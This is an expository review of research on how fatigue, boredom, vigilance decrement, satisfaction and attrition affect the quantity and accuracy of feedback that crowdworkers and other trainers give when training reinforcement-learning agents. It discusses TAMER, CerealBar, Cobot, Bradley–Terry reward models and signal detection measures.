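# Fatigue and Attention Limits of Crowdworkers Who Train AI Agents

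## How crowdworkers train AI agents and what tires them

Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through online labour platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Some of these tasks train AI agents, which are programs that act step by step towards a goal in a game, on a robot or in a conversation. A worker may press a key whenever a game character does something good or bad, or read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it does more of what the workers approved of.

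The method depends on people staying attentive through a repetitive job. Over a long session, a worker may give less feedback, look less closely or contradict an earlier judgement, and the algorithm cannot easily distinguish careless answers from careful ones. Researchers often attribute all of this to fatigue, but the word covers several conditions with different causes. Much of the research also did not involve crowdworkers. A "trainer" is anyone whose feedback an agent learns from, and many trainers in published experiments were students or volunteers. Other experiments replaced the human trainer with a program that computed feedback from the game's true score. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, point out that such synthetic feedback is always reliable, consistent and fast, so experiments that use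 it can miss fatigue altogether.

### Scoring an agent while it plays

For *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) hired Mechanical Turk workers to train an agent in CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a 3D world and collect matching sets of cards. The worker plays the leader, who plans and types instructions, and the agent plays the follower, who carries them out.

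To be recruited, workers had to live in a mainly English-speaking place and have at least 100 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 90 percent. They then took a tutorial and a short quiz on the rules, which paid $0.50 plus a $2 bonus if they qualified, and 108 did. In the game, the worker types an instruction, watches the agent move, and presses a key or an on-screen button for "good" or "bad" at any moment and as often as they like. The worker can also press a reboot button to stop a hopeless attempt, which counts as negative feedback. In the longer of the two experiments, a game had about fourteen instructions, and afterwards the worker rated the agent on a few statements, such as whether it had completed all its tasks.

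Workers earned a bonus for each point scored. A game cost $2.91 on average and workers made about $21.85 an hour, which implies that games lasted under ten minutes. Workers who gave feedback on more than 75 percent of instructions could join an expert pool with a 50 percent higher bonus, but lost their place if they fell below that rate for two rounds. Suhr and Artzi limited each worker to about eight games per agent in each round of training, or roughly an hour of play.

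The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which in this game means the positions of the cards, the obstacles and the two players. An *action* is a move the agent can make, here forward, backward, left, right or stop. The *policy* is the agent's current rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state, written π(a|s). The *reward* is a number that scores an action, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines the reward in advance, for instance as points in the game, and the agent learns to maximize the total over the long run.

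In CerealBar, Suhr and Artzi computed rewards from workers' key presses, counting each good press as +1 and each bad press as −1. After allowing 0.2 seconds for reaction time, they set each action's reward to the sign of the sum of the presses between it and the next action. The presses covered about 63 percent of actions. The researchers raised this to 82 percent by copying a later action's reward to as many as eight earlier steps. When they checked 100 instructions by hand, about 7 percent of the rewards were wrong.

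An older and simpler design is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It assumes that the trainer has an internal scoring rule H(s,a), which gives a number to action a in state s. Each key press is a sample of that rule, and the algorithm fits an estimate Ĥ to the samples. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score, argmax Ĥ(s,a). If a trainer punishes a Tetris agent for placements that leave holes, the predicted score of such placements drops until another placement scores higher. The agent does not add up future rewards, because a person who judges a move has already considered where it leads. When the trainer presses nothing, the algorithm leaves Ĥ unchanged. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer may not be paying attention,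 or may have stopped training because they are content with the agent.

### Comparing two answers

In comparison work, workers judge finished outputs rather than a game in progress. For chatbots, a worker reads a user's question and two answers, marks the better answer, and moves on to the next pair. Researchers use the same format for agents in games and on robots, but workers watch two short video clips instead of reading text.

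Crowdworkers are prepared before they judge an agent's behavior. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, an expert first judged five examples for each task and explained the reasoning to the crowdworkers. Those who were to judge Atari games also had to play for at least ten minutes. Workers then compared two clips and chose "left", "right" or "equal", depending on which did more to help the agent reach its goal. The instructions in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) asked trainers to play for five minutes, since a newcomer often cannot tell from short clips what a game is about. Trainers answered with the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". Some of these trainers were contractors who worked scheduled hours rather than picking up tasks on an open platform.

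Researchers can screen workers during the session. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), researchers gave 78 Mechanical Turk workers twelve questions each about a simulated navigation task. Four were gold questions, whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers dropped 12 workers who did not meet their requirements and kept 445 judgements from the other 66. Pay is often a fixed sum per task. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (2020), Ramesh, Liu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $4.50, about $11 an hour, to rate two recordings of Atari play on a five-point scale. Workers first answered two comprehension questions that also served as an attention check. Less is public about commercial chatbot work. Kaufmann and colleagues could not find out how many people had labelled data for ChatGPT.

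A choice between two answers reveals which one the worker prefers but not by how much. The usual way to get numbers out of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the two scores are equal, the worker picks A half the time. A one-point lead for A raises this to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Researchers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that takes in an answer and predicts its score. They adjust the model to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, which cover far more behaviour than people could judge. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a cycle in which the retrained agent produces new behaviour, the algorithm draws new pairs from it, and workers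 judge those pairs. If the agent's answers become more alike in quality, later pairs are harder to judge, and workers may disagree more even if they are no more tired.

A tired trainer who scores a game live can stop pressing keys while the game continues, so fatigue can show up as missing feedback. A worker who compares answers has to enter a response to reach the next pair and get paid, so any loss of effort must show up in the responses or the time they take.

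### Five conditions that pass for fatigue

Fatigue in the strict sense is a decline in willingness or ability to keep working, caused by the work already done. A worker who has read forty pairs of long answers is less willing or able to evaluate the next pair. A tired worker may resort to satisficing, survey researchers' term for giving a quick and easy answer instead of a considered one. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an extreme form, straightlining, in which a person repeatedly selects the same option whatever the item.

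Boredom comes from monotony, so both easy and hard tasks can cause it. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that training an agent may be unfamiliar at first, but the environment and goal usually stay the same and the questions become repetitive. A bored worker's mind wanders, perhaps to another browser tab, causing an attention lapse, in which the worker judges an item without examining it.

A third condition, which psychologists call *vigilance decrement*, is the worsening detection of rare events during long monitoring. It threatens live scoring most once the agent has become competent, because the trainer then watches a long run of good moves for the occasional bad one. Over eleven rounds of Suhr and Artzi's longer experiment, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from about 67 to 82 percent, and negative presses fell from 10.1 to 4.7 percent of actions. The agent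 was making fewer mistakes, but press counts cannot show whether workers also overlooked a larger share of those that remained.

Satisfaction involves no loss of capacity. The trainer sees nothing to correct because the agent behaves well. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, mostly expected this of the undergraduates who trained their Tetris agent with a plus and a minus key. They called it satisficing, meaning that the trainer accepts the agent's performance as good enough. In survey research, the same term means that workers accept their own answers as good enough, and only this kind of satisficing damages the judgements.

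Finally, some trainers quit because they see no point in continuing, rather than because they are tired or entirely satisfied. In Knox and Stone's earlier Tetris experiment, most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They explained that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

Researchers can measure the amount of feedback, its accuracy against a known right answer, the trainer's consistency when an item is repeated, and the trainer's speed. The table shows how each condition should affect these measures if it acted alone. The entries are predictions from the definitions, not measurements.

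| Condition | Amount of feedback | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness from effort | Falls gradually | Falls, on hard items first | Falls | Slows, then quickens if the worker starts to satisfice |
| Boredom | Becomes patchy | Drops during lapses | Drops during lapses | Becomes erratic |
| Vigilance decrement | Fewer reactions to rare mistakes | More mistakes go unnoticed | Falls for mistakes, which the trainer catches only sometimes | Slower reactions to mistakes |
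| Satisfaction | Falls as the agent improves | Unchanged | Unchanged in comparisons; in live scoring, praise early and silence later for the same action | Unchanged |
| Quitting | Drops to zero | Unchanged until the trainer stops | Unchanged until the trainer stops | Unchanged until the trainer stops |

These measures can mislead. A worker who always clicks "left" looks self-consistent on a repeated pair unless the researcher swaps the two sides. If careless workers quit first, the mean accuracy of those who remain rises even though nobody has improved. Practice also counteracts fatigue, since workers are still learning the task during the first items.

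Accuracy is the hardest of the four to assess. It is simple enough in a game with a score, but questions put to chatbots often have no agreed right answer. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Ziegler and colleagues in which the researchers themselves agreed on only 60 percent of a small subset of language items. Terminology adds to the difficulty. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines a trainer's "consistency level" as the probability that a right-or-wrong signal is correct. This measures accuracy, so a trainer who is wrong in the same way every time would score badly despite being entirely self-consistent.

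### Less feedback and worse feedback

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) makes the common claim about fatigue, that people give less feedback over time and that the quality of their feedback declines. The drop in quantity and the drop in quality are supported by different kinds of evidence.

The survey cites three studies for the first half of its claim, including the undergraduates' Tetris training and an experiment with Cobot, a software agent in an online chat community that learned from its users. Feedback does decline in such studies, but the cause is open. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report elsewhere in the survey that people stop giving feedback once the agent has learned the task, which sounds more like satisfaction than fatigue. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), a study in which Mechanical Turk workers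 trained a virtual dog, suggests that the decline could come from fatigue or from trainers judging each action against how the agent has been behaving, so that they praise an action in a clumsy agent but not in a skilled one.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use "lower quality" to mean less positive feedback, so their claim that quality falls is weaker than it sounds. A trainer who praises less may have raised their standards and may be judging more accurately than before. It is also uncertain whether praise falls, since their survey cites one study in which people became more positive as the agent improved and another in which they praised less as the agent learned what they had taught it. Positive presses by Suhr and Artzi's paid workers rose from 44.9 to 60.3 percent of actions over the eleven rounds. This rise does not rule out a decline within a session, because the figures compare rounds rather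 than the start and end of a sitting, and the bonus scheme rewarded frequent feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues thought it likely that tired trainers judge worse, but in 2023 they knew of no study that had tried to quantify the effect in reinforcement learning.

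## Why trainers give less feedback as a session goes on

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early case of trainers who stopped giving feedback. Its chat agent, Cobot, learned from users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, in a room where five to twenty people were usually chatting. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising sports as a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying quiet. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Virtual hugs and spanks also counted, but less. Cobot learned each user's tastes separately and combined those of the people present.

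Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. The average reward fell over the five months. The total number of rewards and punishments also fell, which suggests that users had not simply come to like Cobot less. Isbell and colleagues suggested that LambdaMOO users, who valued novelty, grew bored with familiar routines, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake.

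The Cobot study's best evidence that trainers were satisfied came from two of the most active. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for M with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred remarks about the mood of the room, and Cobot learned to make these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each user's tastes when that user was present, yet both gave less feedback as the months passed.

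Tiredness from effort is an unlikely cause here, since User M's feedback averaged about four key commands a day. Boredom is harder to rule out, because a user who had seen enough roll calls would also give less feedback. Isbell and colleagues do not report whether M and S were visiting less often, which would also reduce their feedback.

Feedback can also drop within a single sitting. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 museum visitors trained a Mario-playing agent for up to fifteen minutes. Their key presses became more frequent at first and then fell sharply, as in earlier studies of TAMER. The researchers suggested that people tire of pressing buttons, but did not test this.

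Feedback sometimes increases during a session instead. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, although they had expected feedback to fall as people got used to the task. Their 18 participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie could do it alone. Over the first three quarters of training, the number of rewards per action rose, and for many participants it approached or passed one. In interviews, participants explained that they had come to realize their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not respond to it immediately.

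The same participants could also click on an object to give a reward about that object. Many tried this early on and later stopped, and they were right to stop, because the learning algorithm treated these rewards like any other. Participants' beliefs about what worked can explain why they used one kind of feedback more and another less during the same session, which general tiredness cannot easily explain. However, Thomaz and colleagues reported the upward trend only for the first three quarters, so feedback may have dropped in the last quarter, once Sophie had nearly mastered the task.

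None of these trainers were crowdworkers. LambdaMOO users and museum visitors could stop giving feedback without losing any money. In CerealBar, where workers could lose their higher bonus if they stopped giving feedback, they pressed keys more often over the rounds of training.

### Do trainers ease off once the agent plays well?

Knox and colleagues expected satisfied teachers to give much less feedback, perhaps making the agent perform worse, and designed their critique experiment to test this. If they were right, people who thought they were only commenting might train better agents, and designers would have a reason to deceive trainers. The opposing hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would be more engaged, give more feedback and get better results.

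The analysis covered 57 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched a TAMER agent play Tetris. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback. They told the other 30 to critique a recording of a learning agent, although the agent was learning from their feedback too. Students could rate a placement by pressing the plus or minus key, up to four times for a stronger rating. The researchers measured how often students responded in each of nine blocks of 80 pieces. They also saved what the agent had learned by the end of each block and tested it over 20 games.

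The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or in how that frequency changed across the nine blocks. Since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, Knox and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which was 4.67 in favour of no difference. This means the observed frequencies were 4.67 times as probable if the students' role had no effect as they were under a standard spread of possible effects. If both hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no difference would now be about 82 percent. For the agents' final skill, the Bayes factor was 4.28, also in favour of no difference.

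The experiment therefore counts against the idea that teachers ease off more than critics do, but it does not show that teachers keep up their feedback once the agent plays well. Both groups watched a learning agent, and critics have as little to correct as teachers when it plays well, so satisfaction could have reduced feedback equally in both groups. Fatigue could have done the same, and comparing the groups would not reveal either effect. Knox and colleagues tested for differences between the groups but did not report a test of whether feedback fell between the first block and the last.

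The instructions may have hidden any decline in feedback. The researchers told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which in effect asked them to judge every move, and their feedback rate was high. In a follow-up experiment on agents that misbehave when feedback drops, the researchers told students to press a key only if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent. Students training an ordinary agent then gave feedback less often than those in the first experiment. In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, the value of feedback from 26 people also depended on the instructions they received, as well as on how the algorithm interpreted a lack of feedback.

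A sharper test would follow each trainer and note when the agent became competent. If satisfaction is the cause, feedback should drop soon after that point, whether it comes early or late. If fatigue is the cause, feedback should drop after a similar amount of work across trainers, even those whose agents never improve. Tetris would provide enough variation for this test. By the ninth block of the follow-up, 23 of 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100.

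In the follow-up, trainers whose agents did well gave more feedback than the group as a whole. This is weak evidence against the idea that trainers give less feedback simply because they are satisfied with the agent. Diligent trainers probably produce better agents in the first place, so the comparison doesn't show whether a given trainer gives less feedback once the agent improves.

### Why an alert trainer's feedback should shrink

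Even a trainer who is alert and eager to improve the agent may have good reason to give less feedback over time. A dog owner praises a puppy the first time it sits on command but may say nothing the hundredth time. Sitting is as valuable as before, but the puppy now does it anyway. Researchers call feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior *policy-dependent*.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that such feedback resembles a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the *advantage function*:

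A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also chooses the first action by its current policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), summed over the available actions.

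The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation.

Suppose there are two actions, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 0, and the agent picks the good one with probability p. Then the expected value is V = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p. The advantage of the good action is 10 − 10p, and that of the bad action is −10p. The average strength of feedback per step is the absolute value of each advantage weighted by how often the agent picks that action, which gives p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

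| How often the agent picks the good action | Usual value, V | Feedback on the good action | Feedback on the bad action | Average strength per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −9 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | +0.1 | −9.9 | about 0.2 |

Praise for the good action shrinks from 5 to 1 to 0.1, although the action is always worth 10. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that once the policy is optimal, no action can improve on it, so all feedback of this kind is zero or negative.

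The formula describes the strength of feedback, but many interfaces record only whether the trainer pressed a key. Suppose a trainer presses only when the advantage is above 2 or below -2. When the agent picks the good action half the time, the trainer presses on every step. When it picks the good action 90 percent of the time, only mistakes pass the threshold, so the feedback rate falls to 10 percent. At 99 percent, it falls to 1 percent. The trainer now presses a hundredth as often, despite still examining every action and reacting to every mistake.

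By the same arithmetic, feedback can rise before it falls. An agent that picks the good action only 10 percent of the time would receive feedback with an average strength of 1.8, compared with 5 at 50 percent. This fits the early rise and later drop in feedback at the museum. But the visitors had no practice period, so they may also have pressed more at first because they were learning how to train the agent.

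A trainer may reduce feedback on purpose. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to give less praise as the animal adopts the desired behaviour. One of the researchers used this strategy to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it. Each took less than two minutes to train, which is too short for fatigue to explain the drop in praise. However, this trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm used the feedback.

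All three explanations are consistent with falling praise, but trainers' responses to mistakes can help tell them apart. On the advantage account, a rare mistake should draw a stronger reaction than a common one, as the −9.9 in the table illustrates. A tired trainer is more likely to miss the mistake or let it pass. A satisfied trainer may notice it and still do nothing, which is how Isbell and colleagues described Cobot's users. If trainers give less praise and also respond to a smaller share of mistakes, policy-dependent feedback alone cannot explain the decline.

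### Crowdworkers judge a dog by its past

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge actions this way by having their Mechanical Turk workers train the virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50. Negative values ranged from scolding to a mild electric shock, positive values meant praise and treats, and zero meant "do nothing".

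The researchers told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. The worker then trained the dog over three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third, the dog was alright for every group. The dog followed a script, so the workers' feedback had no effect on it.

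The crucial measurement was workers' feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in all three groups. The average was +9.8 after bad earlier behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many workers took part. Their reported averages, spreads and test results would fit groups of roughly fifteen to twenty, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

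Fatigue cannot explain the difference, because all the workers had sat through two short walks before giving the response. The workers differed in the behaviour they had already seen. The experiment provides less evidence about how often people give feedback, because workers had to respond after every step and the session was too short to show a gradual decline.

The crowdworkers clearly took the dog's history into account, but the advantage function only roughly describes how they did so. A dog that always takes the detour is behaving as usual when it takes the detour again, so the advantage is zero. Yet workers punished this dog, on average more heavily than a good dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing its route with the ideal one as well as with its past routes, and they may also have been annoyed that it had ignored two walks' worth of feedback.

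### Averages that fall because people leave

Average feedback can fall during a session even if no trainer slows down, because some trainers leave and the researcher may count them as giving no feedback. For example, if ten trainers each give feedback on 60 percent of the agent's steps and five of them leave after ten minutes, the average counted this way drops to 30 percent, although the remaining five are as active as before.

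The average at time t is the product of two quantities:

F(t) = S(t) × f(t),

where S(t) is the share of trainers still taking part and f(t) is the feedback rate among them. In the example, f stays at 0.6 while S falls from 1 to 0.5. A graph of F alone cannot distinguish this from ten people who all stay and halve their effort.

Leaving the absent trainers out of the average creates a different problem, because the average can then change even when no individual trainer's response rate does. Suppose five trainers respond to 80 percent of steps and five to 20 percent, for an average of 50 percent. The average among those who remain drops to 20 percent if the active trainers leave first, perhaps because their agents learn fastest, and rises to 80 percent if the inactive ones do.

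Cobot's record is especially prone to this distortion. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it twenty times or fewer, and only 15 gave it fifty times or more. User M alone supplied almost a fifth of the total. A few dedicated users could therefore change the overall curve by leaving, so the separate records for M and S are more informative than the average. The museum visitors could also quit before their fifteen minutes were up, so their averaged curve may combine people who slowed down with people who left.

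Knox and colleagues kept the sample constant by analysing only students who stayed for at least 720 pieces. They excluded two critics who had stopped sooner and one student in each group who had not responded. This makes the blocks comparable, because the same people appear in all of them, but it also removes the people most likely to have been tired, bored or discouraged. The curve therefore describes only those who persisted.

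Some models of human feedback distinguish between trainers who don't respond at a given step and trainers who have left. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a method for learning from live human feedback, uses one number for the probability that a trainer responds at a given step and another for the step at which the trainer leaves for good. Researchers can make the same distinction in studies of people by plotting S(t) and f(t) as separate curves. They can also align individual records by the moment each person quit. A gradual decline in feedback before that moment would suggest waning effort or growing satisfaction, while steady feedback until then would point to a sudden decision to stop.

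### How an experiment could isolate fatigue

In most training sessions, the agent improves at the same time as the trainer gets more practice and the work accumulates. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), a study of people training a robotic system that they also controlled with muscle signals, notes that feedback may change because trainers learn the task or because they tire. Measuring feedback at the start and end of an ordinary session cannot separate these two causes.

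Researchers could remove one of these changes by keeping the agent's quality constant. They could script an agent that makes a mistake on one action in five, in random order, throughout the session. The dog in the alright group was such an agent, but workers saw it for only three walks. A test of fatigue would need to last perhaps an hour.

Workers may grow frustrated with an agent that never responds to them, so the researchers could truthfully tell them that they are judging a recording. The critique experiment suggests that knowing this need not reduce feedback, at least among students. The workers would practise until they knew the controls and the rules, so they would have less to learn during the measured part of the session.

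The key test would compare tired and fresh workers watching the same footage. One group would judge fifty minutes of a recording and then a final ten minutes. Another group, chosen at random, would do the practice, watch a short sample of the agent's usual play, and judge only the final ten minutes. They would need the sample because people judge an action partly by what came before it. Both groups would then see the same mistakes and know the agent to be equally unreliable. If the long-session group reacted to fewer of the mistakes, neither satisfaction with an improving agent nor shrinking advantages could explain the difference.

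Boredom could still explain the drop in feedback. To separate it from tiredness, the researchers could change the game's scenery for some workers before the last part of the session while keeping the pace and difficulty the same. If this restored their feedback, monotony would be the likelier cause. Other workers could take a ten-minute break instead, although recovery after a break would fit either explanation. Another group could do the same amount of work with an agent that improved over the hour, to show how much feedback falls when the agent also plays better.

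The researchers would need to choose how to pay workers just as carefully, because a bonus for each key press would encourage tired workers to press without looking. A fixed payment would make lost effort easier to see. The researchers would also need to count everyone who left early. Those who last an hour are probably the people who tire least, so comparing only them with fresh workers would make fatigue look milder than it is.

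## Whether accuracy falls over long sessions, and how to detect it

Trainers who keep giving feedback may still judge less accurately as a session goes on. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly by having people watch a display for rare signals, and often find a decline within minutes. Researchers who pay people to label data for machine learning have found a much smaller decline, even among workers who repeated one task for months. The results differ partly because of the kind of work and partly because of how the researchers measured time.

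### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the test he built. People watched a pointer step around a blank white background and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. This was the first experimental demonstration of the vigilance decrement.

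Accuracy can fall within minutes. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), 130 students watched words flash on a screen for about twelve minutes and responded to the names of four-legged animals, which made up 10% of the words. Over time they detected fewer animals and responded more slowly, though the decline was not steady. Students who also saw decoys such as "lobster" and "canary" got worse over the first three of the five blocks and then recovered somewhat.

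People also differ widely in how their speed changes during a task, so you can't infer much about a particular worker from an average decline. In *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, 332 people did a simple reaction task for twenty minutes. On average they were 14 percent slower in the last four minutes than in the first four, but one person took twice as long and another got 13 percent faster.

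A trainer may miss more of an agent's mistakes late in a session for one of three reasons. They may have become worse at telling bad moves from good ones, which is a loss of *sensitivity*. They may see the difference as well as before but want stronger evidence before pressing "bad", which is a shift in *response bias*. Or they may be having more attention lapses.

Signal detection theory puts numbers on sensitivity and bias. Let H be the share of bad moves that the trainer marks as bad, and F the share of good moves that the trainer wrongly marks as bad. Then

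d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity and c is reluctance to press "bad". The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. The table applies the formulas to an invented trainer, and the last column assumes that one move in ten is bad.

| Trainer | Bad moves marked bad | Good moves marked bad | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
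|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Later, more reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Later, less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |

The reluctant trainer misses 31 percent of the mistakes instead of 16 percent. Overall accuracy still rises, because most moves are good and the trainer now leaves more of the good ones alone. When mistakes are rare, a researcher who tracks only overall accuracy can miss the decline in mistakes caught, which is the decline that matters most for training the agent.

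Psychologists disagree about how often sensitivity really falls. Claypoole and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a consistent loss. Thomson and colleagues, who designed the animal-word task and first ran it online, argued that people mainly become more reluctant to respond, which can look like lost sensitivity when it is calculated with the usual formulas. Claypoole and colleagues repeated the task in a laboratory, but whether their results confirmed the original ones depended on which formula they used.

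Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, estimated all three changes at once in an online experiment where 129 people judged whether the gap between two marks exceeded a limit. Comparing the first and last four minutes, they found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of more reluctance and only weak evidence of lost sensitivity. If trainers decline in the same way, they can still tell good behaviour from bad late in a session, but they look less often and speak up less readily.

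Explanations of the decrement differ too. On one account, demanding monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. On another, monotony lets the mind wander. On a third, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be doing. This would be quite relevant to crowdworkers, who can quickly switch to other paid tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues report evidence for more than one of these explanations. Some experiments found steeper declines on harder tasks, while others found worse performance on easier ones.

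Vigilance experiments resemble live scoring more than comparison work, but even in monitoring work performance does not always decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people reading mammograms did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer. They also discuss Hancock's argument that the decline is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watching, which crowdworkers usually don't have to do.

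Attention may also depend on the platform. Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, gave the same attention task to people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk and found more mind wandering, multitasking and poor performance in the Mechanical Turk group. A lapse rate measured on one platform may therefore be wrong for the other.

### How practice hides a decline

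Practice can raise accuracy by more than tiredness lowers it. For example, a new worker might start at 80 percent accuracy, gain ten points from practice in the first hour and none after that, and lose three points every hour to tiredness. Accuracy would be 87 percent after one hour, 84 after two and 81 after three. Comparing only the start and the end would show a gain of one point, even though tiredness had lowered accuracy by nine points.

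Workers finish some of this learning quickly. Rother, Niemann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, timed 29 students on thirty medical comparisons and found that they had settled into the task after three. Leaving out those three items slightly raised accuracy for 23 of them. Speed can improve for much longer. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied Mechanical Turk workers who checked statements about images, in some cases for months. Their time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, with the largest gains early on.

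A researcher looking for fatigue should let workers practise before the measured part of a session and should also randomise the order of items for each worker. Without random ordering, a run of hard items near the end will look like fatigue, and a run of easy ones will hide it.

### What happens to people who label for hours or months

Labelling data resembles comparison work in that people make one judgement after another, though it is not the same as training an agent. In *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data* (Zhou, Siegel and colleagues, 2018), people drew boxes around corn tassels in field photographs. In *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* (Brenskelle, Guralnick and colleagues, 2020), volunteers looked for leaves, flowers and fruit on pressed plants. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*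 (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language.

| Study | People | Work | Length | Accuracy or agreement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Mechanical Turk workers and 26 students | 80 photographs each | About 40 minutes for workers and 22 for students, at the median pace | Fell by 0.00008 to 0.00095 per image, on a scale from 0 to 1 | About 1% less time per image |
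| Brenskelle and colleagues, online | 392 volunteers | As many images as they liked | One to four months, at will | 82% correct among people who did one image, 96% among those who did over 100 | Did not predict accuracy |
| Brenskelle and colleagues, in person | 18 volunteers | 600 judgements each | 25 to over 160 minutes | Average above 90%; no trend over time reported | Did not predict accuracy |
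| Abdulmumin and colleagues | 3 students | 3,565 tweets, mostly in seven batches | About ten weeks | Agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect | From about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9 |
| Hata and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers with at least 100 tasks: 657, 128 and 177 in three datasets | Describing images; writing questions and answers; checking them | Three to nine months | 97.9% to 96.6%; 88.4% to 87.5%; 88.1% to 89.0% | Checks became 25% faster |

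The corn study comes closest to a paid session. Zhou and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with an expert's box and showed the images in a different random order to each person, so that harder images would not be concentrated at the end. They called the loss of accuracy almost negligible for the paid workers, which fits a loss over all 80 images of about 0.006 for workers with Amazon's "Master" status and 0.02 for the others. The time per image fell by more than half. The loss is harder to call negligible for the students, who worked for course credit and began less accurate. Their scores fell by about 0.075.

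There are two reasons for caution. The researchers left out the 31 of 131 paid workers who did not finish, which may make fatigue look milder than it was. The session was also not always continuous. One image took more than four hours, probably because the worker left and came back.

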